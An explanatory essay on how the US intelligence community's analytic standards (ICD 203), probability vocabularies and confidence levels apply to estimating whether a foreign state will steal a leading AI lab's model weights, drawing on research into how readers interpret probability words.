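# US intelligence analytic standards and the assessment of threats to AI developers

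## What the standards are and the question put to them

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the standards for written analysis in the US intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees those agencies, issued it in 2007 and replaced it with a new version in 2015. It governs how analysts express probabilities, describe their sources and address explanations that compete with their own. The agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for making an analyst's reasoning explicit and reducing bias.

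The agencies developed these tools for questions about foreign governments, armies and terrorist groups. Companies that build advanced AI now raise a question of the same type, because they hold something a foreign state might want to steal:

*Will a top-priority state operation copy the weights of a leading US lab's best model within twelve months?*

This is the working question. A "top-priority state operation" is the highest of the research institute RAND's five classes of attacker (OC1 to OC5), so the term excludes criminal gangs and lone hackers. "Copy" means that the attacker ends up with the complete weights somewhere the lab does not control. "Will" is a stronger claim than "could", because a state may have the means and decide against it, or try and miss the deadline. After twelve months, somebody can, at least in principle, check whether the answer was right.

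### What a thief would get, and who knows about it

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, software has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of these steps, the weights encode the model's abilities. Anyone who has the final weights, the program and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer.

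A lab spends heavily on chips, electricity, failed attempts and researchers' salaries to find the values of a model's weights, and a thief can copy them without any of that spending. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief also escapes the developer's controls. A lab can watch for misuse and close accounts only while it decides where the model runs, and a thief with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. However, newer models overtake a stolen one, and its weights do not contain the know-how for training its successor.

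Distillation is an easier way to get part of the same benefit. A developer puts large numbers of questions to somebody else's model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This can copy abilities without copying weights, and it requires only access to the model, not a break-in, so it does not count as a "yes" to the working question. Proof that a foreign company distilled a US model would bear on the question in opposite ways, because it would show both that the company wants the model's abilities and that it has a way to get them that makes theft less necessary.

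The evidence on actual theft is thin, and no single analyst sees all of it. Intelligence agencies may know what foreign services are after, but they classify it. The companies hold the network logs, access records and results of their own security tests, and they have reasons to keep these private because publishing them can worry customers and help attackers. The public sees some court cases, company statements and research reports, often from people with an interest in how the matter looks. There is also no long record of past cases from which to estimate how often theft occurs. Because stealing a file leaves the original in place, a lab might not notice that its model weights had been stolen, so a year without a reported theft is only weak evidence that none took place.

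### How the standards arose

Two intelligence failures led to the directive. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies had scattered information about the hijackers but did not put it together. In October 2002, the agencies confidently judged, on weak sources, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They published this judgment in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint product. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

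The first failure did more to shape the law that followed. In *Senate Report 108-359*, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs wrote that its reform bill was meant to turn a Cold War organisation into an integrated one that could use all its capabilities against terrorism. The final law, the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, created the post of DNI, and one whole title carries out recommendations of the commission on the September 11 attacks. Only a few short sections of the law cover analysis.

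Those sections still became the basis of ICD 203. In section 1019 Congress ordered the new director to make one person or office responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective, independent of political considerations, drawn from all available sources and consistent with proper analytic tradecraft (the agencies' term for working methods). ICD 203 adopted these as its five standards, in a different order and with little change in wording. Congress also listed points for reviewers to check in each product: the description of sources, the expression of uncertainty, the separation of intelligence from analysts' assumptions and, where appropriate, alternative analyses. These are now the first four of the directive's nine tradecraft standards.

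The first version of Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 is dated 21 June 2007. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed its replacement on 2 January 2015, and that version is still the core of the current text, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI has since amended it twice, but sources conflict on the dates, with one giving January 2022 and another June 2023.

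The January date belongs to an amendment about the analytic ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure. That date cannot be right, because the amendment cites a memorandum of 22 August 2022 and the office must have signed it after that day. If only the month is wrong, the true date lies between September and December 2022. The other amendment requires agency heads to ensure that their analysts receive training in the standards every year. June 2023 fits it well. According to the statutory notes in Counsel Stack's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, a law of 23 December 2022 required the DNI to have every agency set up such training within 180 days, by 21 June 2023. It is therefore safest to say that the directive was first issued in 2007, reissued in 2015, and amended twice, probably in the second half of 2022 and then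 in June 2023.

The amendments make little difference to anyone applying the standards, because they changed only the duties around them. The unamended text of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* contains the same five analytic standards and nine tradecraft standards, worded identically. The ombuds, formerly the head of an office group, became an independent senior executive with no other post in ODNI, and the general duty to cover the standards in training became an annual one.

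The standards may change again. An April 2026 copy of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists ICD 203, under a notice that the community's policies are being reviewed for compliance with "Executive direction". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill of 20 May, has a section headed "Analytic standards for all-source intelligence products". According to an unofficial account by PolicyRisk, the section would write standards of objectivity, timeliness and tradecraft into statute, include them in analysts' performance reviews, and largely exempt very short products and most items in the President's Daily Brief from the tradecraft standards. The committee recommended passage in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), printed on 5 August. A statute would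 be harder to withdraw than a directive, which a DNI can rewrite.

### Five standards, and nine inside the fifth

Under the directive every analytic product has to meet five standards.

The objectivity standard requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions, use methods that reveal and reduce bias, and consider contrary information. They should revise earlier judgments when new developments call for it.

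*Independent of political consideration.* An analyst may not shape a judgment to suit an audience, an agenda or a policy. This is a real risk on the working question, because a high estimate helps people who want stricter rules for AI labs and a low one helps their opponents.

*Timely.* The analysis must reach its readers while they can still act on it.

*Based on all available sources.* Analysts should also identify important gaps in their information and work with intelligence collectors to fill them. An outsider judging a lab's security can at most identify the gaps, because they have no collectors to work with.

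*Carried out according to the tradecraft standards.* There are nine of these:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty of the major judgments.
3. Keep underlying intelligence apart from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Show why the analysis matters to its customer, and what follows from it.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front.
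7. Explain how the judgment differs from earlier ones, or that it does not.
8. Make accurate judgments, including the difficult ones.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

The nine standards cover both substance and presentation, and they differ in force. Almost all of them use the word "should". "Must" appears only in the second standard, which requires analysts to use a fixed set of terms for likelihood, each with a percentage range, and forbids them to put a likelihood and a confidence level (how firm the basis of the judgment is) in the same sentence. The directive is therefore stricter about how analysts phrase a conclusion than about how they reach it.

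The third standard, which requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, is easy to break. Suppose a lab reports that an intruder reached one of its servers. The report is information. Saying the intruder was after the weights is a judgment, and believing the lab's logs recorded everything the intruder did is an assumption. The summary "a state-backed group attempted to steal the model" combines all three, so a reader can't tell which part would lose support if the logs turned out to have gaps. Under the directive, analysts should state an assumption openly whenever an argument depends on it or it fills a gap in the information, and explain how the judgment would be affected if the assumption proved false.

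The seventh standard matters for anything published at intervals, such as a yearly threat report. If last year's edition called theft of model weights unlikely and this year's calls it likely, the reader needs to know whether new information came in or the authors reasoned differently about the old information. ODNI warns against using boilerplate to explain such changes.

The eighth standard, on accuracy, says that analysts should not avoid hard judgments to lower the risk of being wrong, and that they should state the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect. An answer to the working question can include all three, and "it is impossible to know" would be a poor answer under this standard. ODNI says accuracy can be checked afterwards, once all the necessary information is available. If a theft goes unnoticed, that may never happen, and a forecaster who put the chance of it at 5%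 could go on looking right after being wrong.

### Whom the directive binds

ICD 203 applies to the intelligence community as the National Security Act defines it. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) puts the number of agencies at 18. The President can add parts of other departments, and so can the DNI jointly with the department's head. The standards do not cover purely law-enforcement information. Where a document mixes such information with intelligence, they govern only the intelligence and the analysis of it. They would therefore cover a Federal Bureau of Investigation intelligence assessment of what foreign services want from AI companies, but not the Bureau's criminal case file on an engineer who took files from an AI company.

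ICD 203 does not bind AI companies or think tanks. When a lab publishes a threat report, or RAND publishes ratings of the ways a thief might reach a model's weights, no rule obliges them to use the directive's terms or describe their sources as it requires. Their documents can still be compared with the directive, but a departure from it is not a breach. Such comparisons are fairly common. The *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) brought experts together to compare how US agencies, private firms, universities and the partner services of the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) apply such standards.

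An outside organisation cannot easily copy the system for checking analysts' work. Each agency must run its own programme to evaluate products against the standards and report on it yearly, and ODNI runs a review across the whole community. An archived ODNI page, *Objectivity*, describes staff evaluating hundreds of finished products and interviewing senior customers. An analyst who thinks a product is biased can go to the ombuds in confidence. In December 2025 Congress dropped the annual briefing it used to receive on the reviews but added a yearly survey of analysts on objectivity, according to notes reproduced by Counsel Stack. A company's threat team that adopts ICD 203 has nobody outside the team to evaluate its work unless it arranges for that too.

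### No technique by name

In section 1017 of the 2004 act, the U.S. Congress gave the DNI 180 days to set up a process and name somebody responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate". It described this as "red-team analysis", in which a separate group argues against the first group's conclusion. The act therefore requires a process but leaves discretion about when to use it. Congress did not mention structured techniques, competing hypotheses or any procedure other than red-teaming in this section or in the two others on analytic quality, 1019 and 1020. The literature on structured techniques sometimes credits the act with making them compulsory, but the text does not go that far.

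ICD 203 is no more specific. It requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias" but does not name any. The fourth tradecraft standard defines analysis of alternatives as the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses to explain events, explore near-term outcomes or imagine possible futures. According to ODNI, this analysis matters most when uncertainty is large, the subject is complex, or an improbable event would have a high impact. The working question meets all three conditions. But the directive prescribes no method beyond requiring that the evaluation be systematic. Agencies choose which techniques to teach, and evidence that one technique fails would not affect the requirement to consider alternatives.

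An analyst could meet the fourth standard on the working question in a page of ordinary prose. Alongside the judgment that a state will copy the weights, she would list the alternatives: the state gets enough from distillation, it saves its best access for a more capable model, or it tries and the lab stops it. For each, she would give the assumptions it rests on, how likely it is, and an indicator that would change that likelihood if detected, such as intruders in the systems where a lab stores its weights. Her agency decides whether she fills in a matrix first.

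## Words for probability and the numbers behind them

The strictest rule in ICD 203 concerns the words analysts use for likelihood. The problem it addresses is half a century older than the directive. In March 1951, US agencies published NIE 29-51, which assessed the chance that the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. It concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

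Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, described the aftermath in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days after publication, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his staff had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, all of whom had approved the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, so they disagreed about whether an invasion was more likely than not.

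Kent and a lawyer on the board, Maxwell Foster, then tried to set a standard vocabulary. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but decided that intelligence evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second chart started from the numbers and had five bands: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They reserved "possible" for important matters on which nobody could give odds, and allowed no adjective in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

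The agencies did not adopt the chart. Its opponents, whom Kent called "poets", held that writing about uncertain human affairs can convey only a general sense, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Kent thought their one strong point was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, so a writer who chooses each word exactly may still be misunderstood.

David Wark, a contemporary of Kent's in intelligence, tested this. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, he asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to give a percentage, in steps of ten, for each of 41 expressions. He counted a consensus if at least 70% of answers lay within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" passed, with 90% of analysts and 86% of policy officers in that range. "Serious possibility" failed, with 49% and 55%, and the answers ran from about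 25% to 95%. Policy officers also tended to assign lower probabilities than analysts did, as in the misunderstanding over Yugoslavia. Wark suspected that many people who disliked numerical definitions had not replied, so the real agreement was probably somewhat weaker. Even so, the survey supports a fixed list, since people already share a rough meaning for only some of the expressions.

### The American and British scales

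US agencies adopted a fixed list of probability terms with numbers in stages. According to *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015), the National Intelligence Council, which produces the National Intelligence Estimates, first ranked eight terms without assigning them numbers, and the percentages came later. ODNI now gives analysts two rows of seven terms and requires them to use one row or the other. It strongly discourages mixing the rows, and a product that mixes them must include a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing.

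Britain has its own scale, the Probability Yardstick, which Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s and the rest of the British assessment community later adopted. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, published the current version in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| ICD 203, first row | ICD 203, second row | Range | British term | Range |
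|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40 to under 50% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
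| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95 to under 100% |

Neighbouring American bands share an endpoint, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The same happens at 5, 45, 55, 80 and 95%. People tend to pick round numbers like these, and when they do, two analysts with the same estimate can correctly use different words.

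The British bands have gaps of about five points between them. Every multiple of 5% has a term except 50%, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of it and "likely" starts at 55%. An analyst who thinks in five-point steps therefore has to judge an event either more or less likely than not. The gaps are deliberate. Defence Intelligence (2023) explained that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy.

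The older British scale that Ho and colleagues examined gave every term a different range from its American counterpart. The current ranges are closer, but the same word can still mislead an ally. A British "unlikely" stops at about 35%, whereas an American one can mean 44%. NATO's scale, reproduced in Mandel and Irwin's *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), has only five terms, and its "likely" covers 60% to 90%. An event with an 85% chance is therefore "likely" on NATO's scale, "very likely" on the American scale and "highly likely" on the British one.

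ICD 203 has no term for a chance below 1%, so an analyst describing a one-in-a-thousand event has to write the number. The British "remote chance" extends down towards zero, but it covers both one in twenty and one in ten thousand. The difference matters most when the harm would be severe, because how much a lab should spend on preventing a theft depends on which figure is closer to the truth. Other fields make finer distinctions at the ends of their scales. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "exceptionally unlikely" for under 1%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the IPCC scale with the European Food Safety Authority's, which reserves "almost certain" for 99% and above.

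### What readers take the words to mean

A standard scale helps only if readers know it or already use the words in roughly the same way. The psychologist Thomas Wallsten and his colleagues devised a way to measure what people mean by such words. They asked people to rate how well a given probability, say 20%, fits a given phrase, from "not at all" to "absolutely". The ratings for probabilities from 0 to 100% form a curve for each phrase. The curve's peak marks the number that fits best, its width shows how vague the phrase is, and the point where it crosses the next phrase's curve is a natural boundary between the two.

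Ho and colleagues used this method with 34 Canadian intelligence analysts, who rated eight terms at eleven probabilities each, and checked the results with 27 British analysts. Both of these small groups put the terms in the expected order, but their ranges did not match the official ones. A larger test on climate reports gave a similar result. The researchers derived ranges from the answers of more than 300 Americans and tried them on British and Australian readers. Only 25 to 27% of the readers' best estimates fell within the IPCC's official ranges, although the readers had access to the official table. Between 40 and 50% fell within the ranges derived from the Americans' answers.

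Part of that failure is specific to the IPCC's scale, on which "likely" means anything above 66% and so includes everything that is "very likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 terms, whose ranges do not overlap in this way. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed each person eight statements from published US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". They randomly assigned each person to one of four formats: the words alone, the words with a link to the full table, the words with a pop-up showing the range, or the words followed by the range in brackets. Each person then gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the report's writers meant.

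The main measure was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one, as a share of the total range they cover together. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% shares 10 percentage points with the official range of 5 to 20%. Together the two ranges cover 19 points, so the overlap is about 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with official range | Best estimates inside official range |
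|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The table and the pop-up did little because people ignored them. Fewer than half clicked the link at all, and those who did clicked it for about two of the eight statements. In an earlier climate study by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, readers opened the linked table only about one time in eight. These results count against the usual practice of printing the scale at the front or back of a report. Some readers who saw the range in brackets may just have copied it into their answers, but copying still gives them the writer's range, which is the aim.

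The overlap measure understates agreement because readers lose points for giving a range narrower than the official one. When Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data with a measure without this penalty, agreement rose in every format, and the brackets kept their advantage.

Mandel and Irwin also ran their own experiment, using the NATO scale with 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada. Each participant saw the scale, then a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians that used a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), the word with its range, or the range alone. When the forecast used only the word, 40% of best estimates fell within the official range. The figure was 69% when the forecast gave the range, whether or not it also included the word.

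Many of those who saw only a word seem not to have turned it into a probability. About 37% of them answered within one percentage point of 50%, whether the word was "likely" or "unlikely", compared with 9% of those who saw both the word and its range. The scenario may have exaggerated this, since the forecast was that *half* of the civilians would survive or die, which may have prompted answers of 50%. But everyone saw that forecast, so its wording cannot by itself explain the difference between formats.

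Neither experiment tested officials who read intelligence for a living, and those officials may know the scale better. Wark's policy officers also agreed fairly well on the common terms without any scale. It is therefore uncertain how much brackets would help government readers, though a lab's board members or newspaper readers are probably more like the people in these samples.

Readers have more trouble with "unlikely" than with "likely". In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, estimates for the negative terms had a standard deviation of about 21 points, against 13 for the positive ones. The average reader also took "unlikely" to mean between 22 and 29%, although its official range reaches 45%. If an analyst puts the chance of theft of model weights at 40% and correctly writes "unlikely", many readers will think the chance is closer to 25%.

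### The case for plain numbers

If the numbers in brackets account for most of the benefit, an analyst could simply give the number. Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed the research and concluded that the agencies should reconsider their reliance on words. Numbers are harder to elicit from analysts, and readers who are poor at arithmetic may misunderstand them. But Dhami and Mandel argued that training and practice can reduce those problems, whereas words are inherently vague.

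Probability words also encourage or discourage action. Kent noticed that an analyst who sees a 30% chance of something important and follows the chart by writing "improbable" will sound much more dismissive than intended. Later experiments found the same effect. In one that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other people gave the two phrases the same numerical probability. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words communicated an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers communicated a probability more clearly than a recommendation. This is a serious drawback of words for analysts whose rules forbid them to push a policy. For example,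 a board is more likely to move on to the next item if it reads "theft of the weights is unlikely" than if it reads "there is a 30% chance of theft".

The agencies' main objection to numbers is false precision. PHIA says it uses words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would make them look more exact than they are. This objection doesn't apply to a range in brackets, because "likely (55–80%)" is exactly as precise as the scale behind the word. For single figures, the question is whether analysts can distinguish 60% from 75% or are only putting a number on a hunch. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into coarse categories like those of the official scales. Accuracy fell, so at least some of the finer detail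 was informative. However, the tournament's questions could be resolved while it was running, and forecasters get much less feedback on weight theft.

Others worry that decision makers will treat a numerical guess as a measurement and act rashly on it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical assessments were less willing to support risky action and more open to gathering further information. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the weaker estimators. This is a reason to train analysts before asking them for numbers, and even brief training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials,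 found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

Using numbers instead of words can also affect an analyst's reputation, but the evidence is mixed. Collins and Mandel found that when forecasters gave an event a low probability, using numbers helped their credibility if the forecast was wrong and hurt it if the forecast was right. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

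From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes had analysts in a Canadian government intelligence unit put a figure from 0/10 to 10/10 after each probability word, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". In his account, which Wintle and colleagues relate, the analysts resisted at first, partly because percentages might look like the output of a calculation. He says they got used to the practice and that it made people pay more attention to the judgments themselves. This is one manager's report on his own unit, so it shows little more than that numbers are workable. ICD 203 requires the words but does not forbid a number beside them, so US analysts can do the same. On the present evidence, writing both in the sentence is the best practice available under the directive.

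### Four steps that are each likely

Another advantage of numbers is that analysts can calculate with them. In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) point out that experts regularly have to combine several estimates expressed in words, although nobody teaches people to do arithmetic on words. This is a practical difficulty in assessing a theft of model weights, because the operation has several parts that an analyst will often rate separately.

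Suppose the attackers must do four things: get into the lab's network, reach the systems that hold the weights, get past the controls on copying, and move the whole file out before the lab stops them. An analyst rates each step "likely", or 55 to 80%. It is tempting to conclude that the theft is likely. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds of the others, the chance that all four succeed is the product of the four probabilities:

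- at the bottom of the band, 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.09
- at the top of the band, 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.41

The joint chance of the four steps is therefore between about 9 and 41%, which is "very unlikely" or "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale. For the whole operation to be "likely", each step would need a probability of at least 86%.

The assumption that the steps are independent is probably wrong. An analyst might not know how good the attacking team is, and might see an even chance that it is excellent, with a 95% probability of passing each step, or mediocre, with a 40% probability. Each step then has a probability of 67.5%, in the middle of "likely", and multiplying the four figures gives 21%. The correct answer is the average of the two teams' chances of passing every step, about 81% and 3%, which is 42%. This is twice as high because the team's skill affects every step.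 If a team that can manage one step can manage them all, the joint chance is the same as that of a single step, 55 to 80%.

Steps can also work against each other. A fast, noisy break-in may make the first step easier but alert the defenders, making it harder to get the file out. The chance that both steps succeed is then lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

An analyst can avoid the problem by rating each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. The second rating, for example, would be the chance that the attackers reach the weights *given that they are already in the network*. The product of such ratings is correct whether or not the steps are independent. An analyst who instead rates each step in isolation needs to consider what the steps have in common before multiplying.

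### One very unlikely operation, ten times

Repeated attempts, by contrast, raise the chance of success. If a single operation against a lab is "very unlikely" to succeed (5 to 20%) and the attackers make ten independent attempts in a year, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, about 0.60, at the low end of the band and 0.80^10, about 0.11, at the high end. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 40 to 89%. This ranges from "unlikely" to "very likely", depending on where in the 5 to 20% band the analyst's estimate lay, which the term "very unlikely" does not show.

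Correlation between attempts usually lowers the overall chance of success, whereas correlation between required steps raised it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the lab has a weakness this attacker can exploit. If it does, each attempt has an even chance of working, and if it doesn't, no attempt can work. Each attempt then has a 10% chance overall. Ten independent attempts at 10% would give a 65% chance of at least one success, but here the chance is about 20%. All the attempts depend on the same weakness, so once the first few have failed, the attacker has good reason to think that the rest will too. If the attempts always succeed or fail together, making ten gives the same chance of success as making one.

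Real campaigns lie between these cases. Ten emails carrying the same malicious attachment are close to a single attempt. Approaches through an employee, a supplier and an unpatched server have less in common, so each adds more to the chance that at least one succeeds. Attackers also learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, but defenders who notice a failed attempt may close the route it used.

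### What a threat statement has to specify

A likelihood term therefore means little unless the reader knows which events and what period it covers. "Theft of model weights by a foreign state is very unlikely" might refer to one operation or to a year of them, and the ten-attempt calculation shows how much those probabilities can differ. Similarly, if the chance of theft is 5% in each month and the months are independent, the chance of at least one theft over twelve months is 46%.

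The target also needs to be defined precisely. The working question refers to "a leading US lab's best model", which could mean one particular lab or any of several. If there are five such labs and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is 41% if the cases are independent, and 10% if the same weakness would expose them all. An analyst advising a lab's board needs the figure for that lab, while one advising a government probably needs the chance that at least one lab loses its weights.

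An estimate also has to specify who the actor is and how capable it is. An estimate for one country's services is lower than one that covers every state with the means. The estimate should also state whether it assumes that the actor tries. If a state has a 40% chance of success when it makes a serious effort, but only an even chance of making one, its overall chance of success is 20%.

Verbs can also make an estimate ambiguous. Kent warned that "could" had two uses, as a synonym for "possible" and as a short way of saying that someone has a capability. Wark's respondents most often read it as a 50% chance, though they did not agree closely. A report that a state "could steal" a lab's model may mean only that the state has skilled hackers, but some readers will take it to mean a 50% chance of theft. Under PHIA's standards, British analysts should state and explain the meaning of any probability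 language outside the yardstick.

An answer to the working question might read, with an invented figure: "It is very unlikely (about 15%) that any state's top-priority operations will copy the complete weights of the best model of at least one of these five labs during 2027." The estimate covers every attempt in the year, so readers do not have to combine the probabilities of separate attempts. The analyst should then give the assumptions behind the figure, including roughly how many serious attempts they expect and how much those attempts have in common. The number of attempts may be the weakest of these assumptions, because outsiders rarely see the failed ones. A reader with a better estimate of that number can use it to recalculate the answer.

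## Confidence levels and the description of sources

Analysts add a confidence level, usually low, moderate or high, to tell readers how firm the basis of an estimate is, because a likelihood term cannot show this. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and that figure rests on a good understanding of coins. An analyst may also give an unfamiliar hacking group a 50% chance of breaking into a lab's network, but here the figure may mean only that she has no reason to lean either way.

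The difference affects how much new evidence should change an estimate. Three heads in a row should leave the estimate for the coin at 50%. Suppose the hacking group tries three times and gets in each time. If the analyst began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, her estimate rises from 50% to 80% under the standard formula (successes plus one, divided by attempts plus two). If she had already seen the group succeed in 50 of 100 attempts, the same three successes would raise her estimate only from 50% to about 51%.

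Under ODNI's ICD 203, analysts can base their confidence in a judgment on its logic, the quantity and quality of the source material, and their understanding of the topic. They should also explain what causes their uncertainty, such as old or missing information. The directive doesn't define what separates low, moderate and high confidence, or require analysts to use these levels. Its only firm rule about them is that analysts who use them must not put a level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

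"We have low confidence that theft of the weights is unlikely" breaks ODNI's rule against stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Some readers will take it to mean that theft is likely. An analyst who follows the rule would write, "Theft of the weights this year is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have not seen the lab's logs." This wording makes it clear that the low confidence applies to the evidence, and the reader knows what would raise it.

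### How confidence levels entered the estimates

A National Intelligence University study released by ODNI (2024) covers the history of this language up to April 2019. In the 1950s, analysts applied "confidence" mostly to numbers, such as estimates of Soviet industrial production. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving a percentage for the likelihood of a judgment and a letter for confidence in its sources, then dropped the experiment. Explicit confidence levels became more common after 2000, but analysts rarely defined them. The October 2002 Iraq estimate, for example, used them without explanation.

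The 2007 version of ICD 203 directed analysts to state and explain their level of confidence, but did not define the levels. Most agencies adopted the same three levels but used different criteria for them. They all put the quality of the sources first, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Two agencies could therefore both report "moderate confidence" and mean different things.

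The ban on combining probability and confidence in a sentence came from readers' complaints. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, responded to frustrated senior officials by telling the National Intelligence Council and the contributors to the President's Daily Brief to state them separately. ODNI put the rule into the 2015 directive. The university's researchers concluded that the directive had not ended the confusion, since agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. They also saw an apparent default to "moderate" in most products. If so, the label does little to help readers tell one judgment from another. The researchers wanted the agencies to consider refining or replacing confidence levels but did not commit to a particular substitute.

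Kristan Wheaton, who taught intelligence studies at Mercyhurst University, had made a more basic complaint in 2008. Wheaton's *Looking at the Fine Print* examined a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. The estimate judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be able to produce and reprocess enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015, but it gave no likelihood. "Will not" implies certainty, whereas "we judge" implies an estimate, so the reader cannot tell whether the judgement had an 80% or a 99% chance of being right.

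Wheaton considered several meanings of "confidence" in the sentence. It might describe how sure the analysts felt, but people tend to feel more certain as they get more information, even when they become no more accurate. It might mean likelihood, but the estimate had separate terms for that. The closest fit was a margin of error, like the "plus or minus 3%" of an opinion poll, but that makes no sense without a number or a probability word. He concluded that he did not know what the agencies meant, and suspected that they might not know either.

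### Almost certain, with low confidence

The university's study uses two invented judgments to show how the two scales interact. The researchers consider it plausible to judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but nonsensical to judge with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade.

Arithmetic supports them if low confidence means that the right figure could be very different. An analyst who is unsure of the right probability should give the average of the figures she thinks possible, weighted by how plausible each one is. Suppose she sees a one-in-ten chance that the right figure is only 50%. Even if she is sure that it is otherwise 100%, her average is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, so she cannot consistently say 97%.

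Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* describes how CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 on a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden had no real doubt that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but he gave that judgment only low confidence because his analysts had found no plant for reprocessing the fuel and no work on a weapon. Bush's policy allowed a pre-emptive attack only against an imminent threat, and he decided that a low-confidence judgment could not justify a strike.

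Friedman and Zeckhauser explain such cases by splitting confidence into three parts. *Reliability of available evidence* is how far a judgment depends on evidence about the case at hand rather than on what the analyst already believed. A doctor can be nearly certain, before running any tests, that a patient does not have a particular disease because the disease is rare. *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely sensible people could differ about the right probability. The Freedonia example depends on this part. *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further study, given the time and resources available.

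Hayden's judgment was consistent because he had little direct evidence but did not think other conclusions were reasonable. The same can happen with the working question. Someone might be almost certain that no state copied a particular lab's weights last Tuesday, because such events must be rare on any given day, yet have no evidence about that lab. A reader given only "low confidence" would not know which of the three parts was weak.

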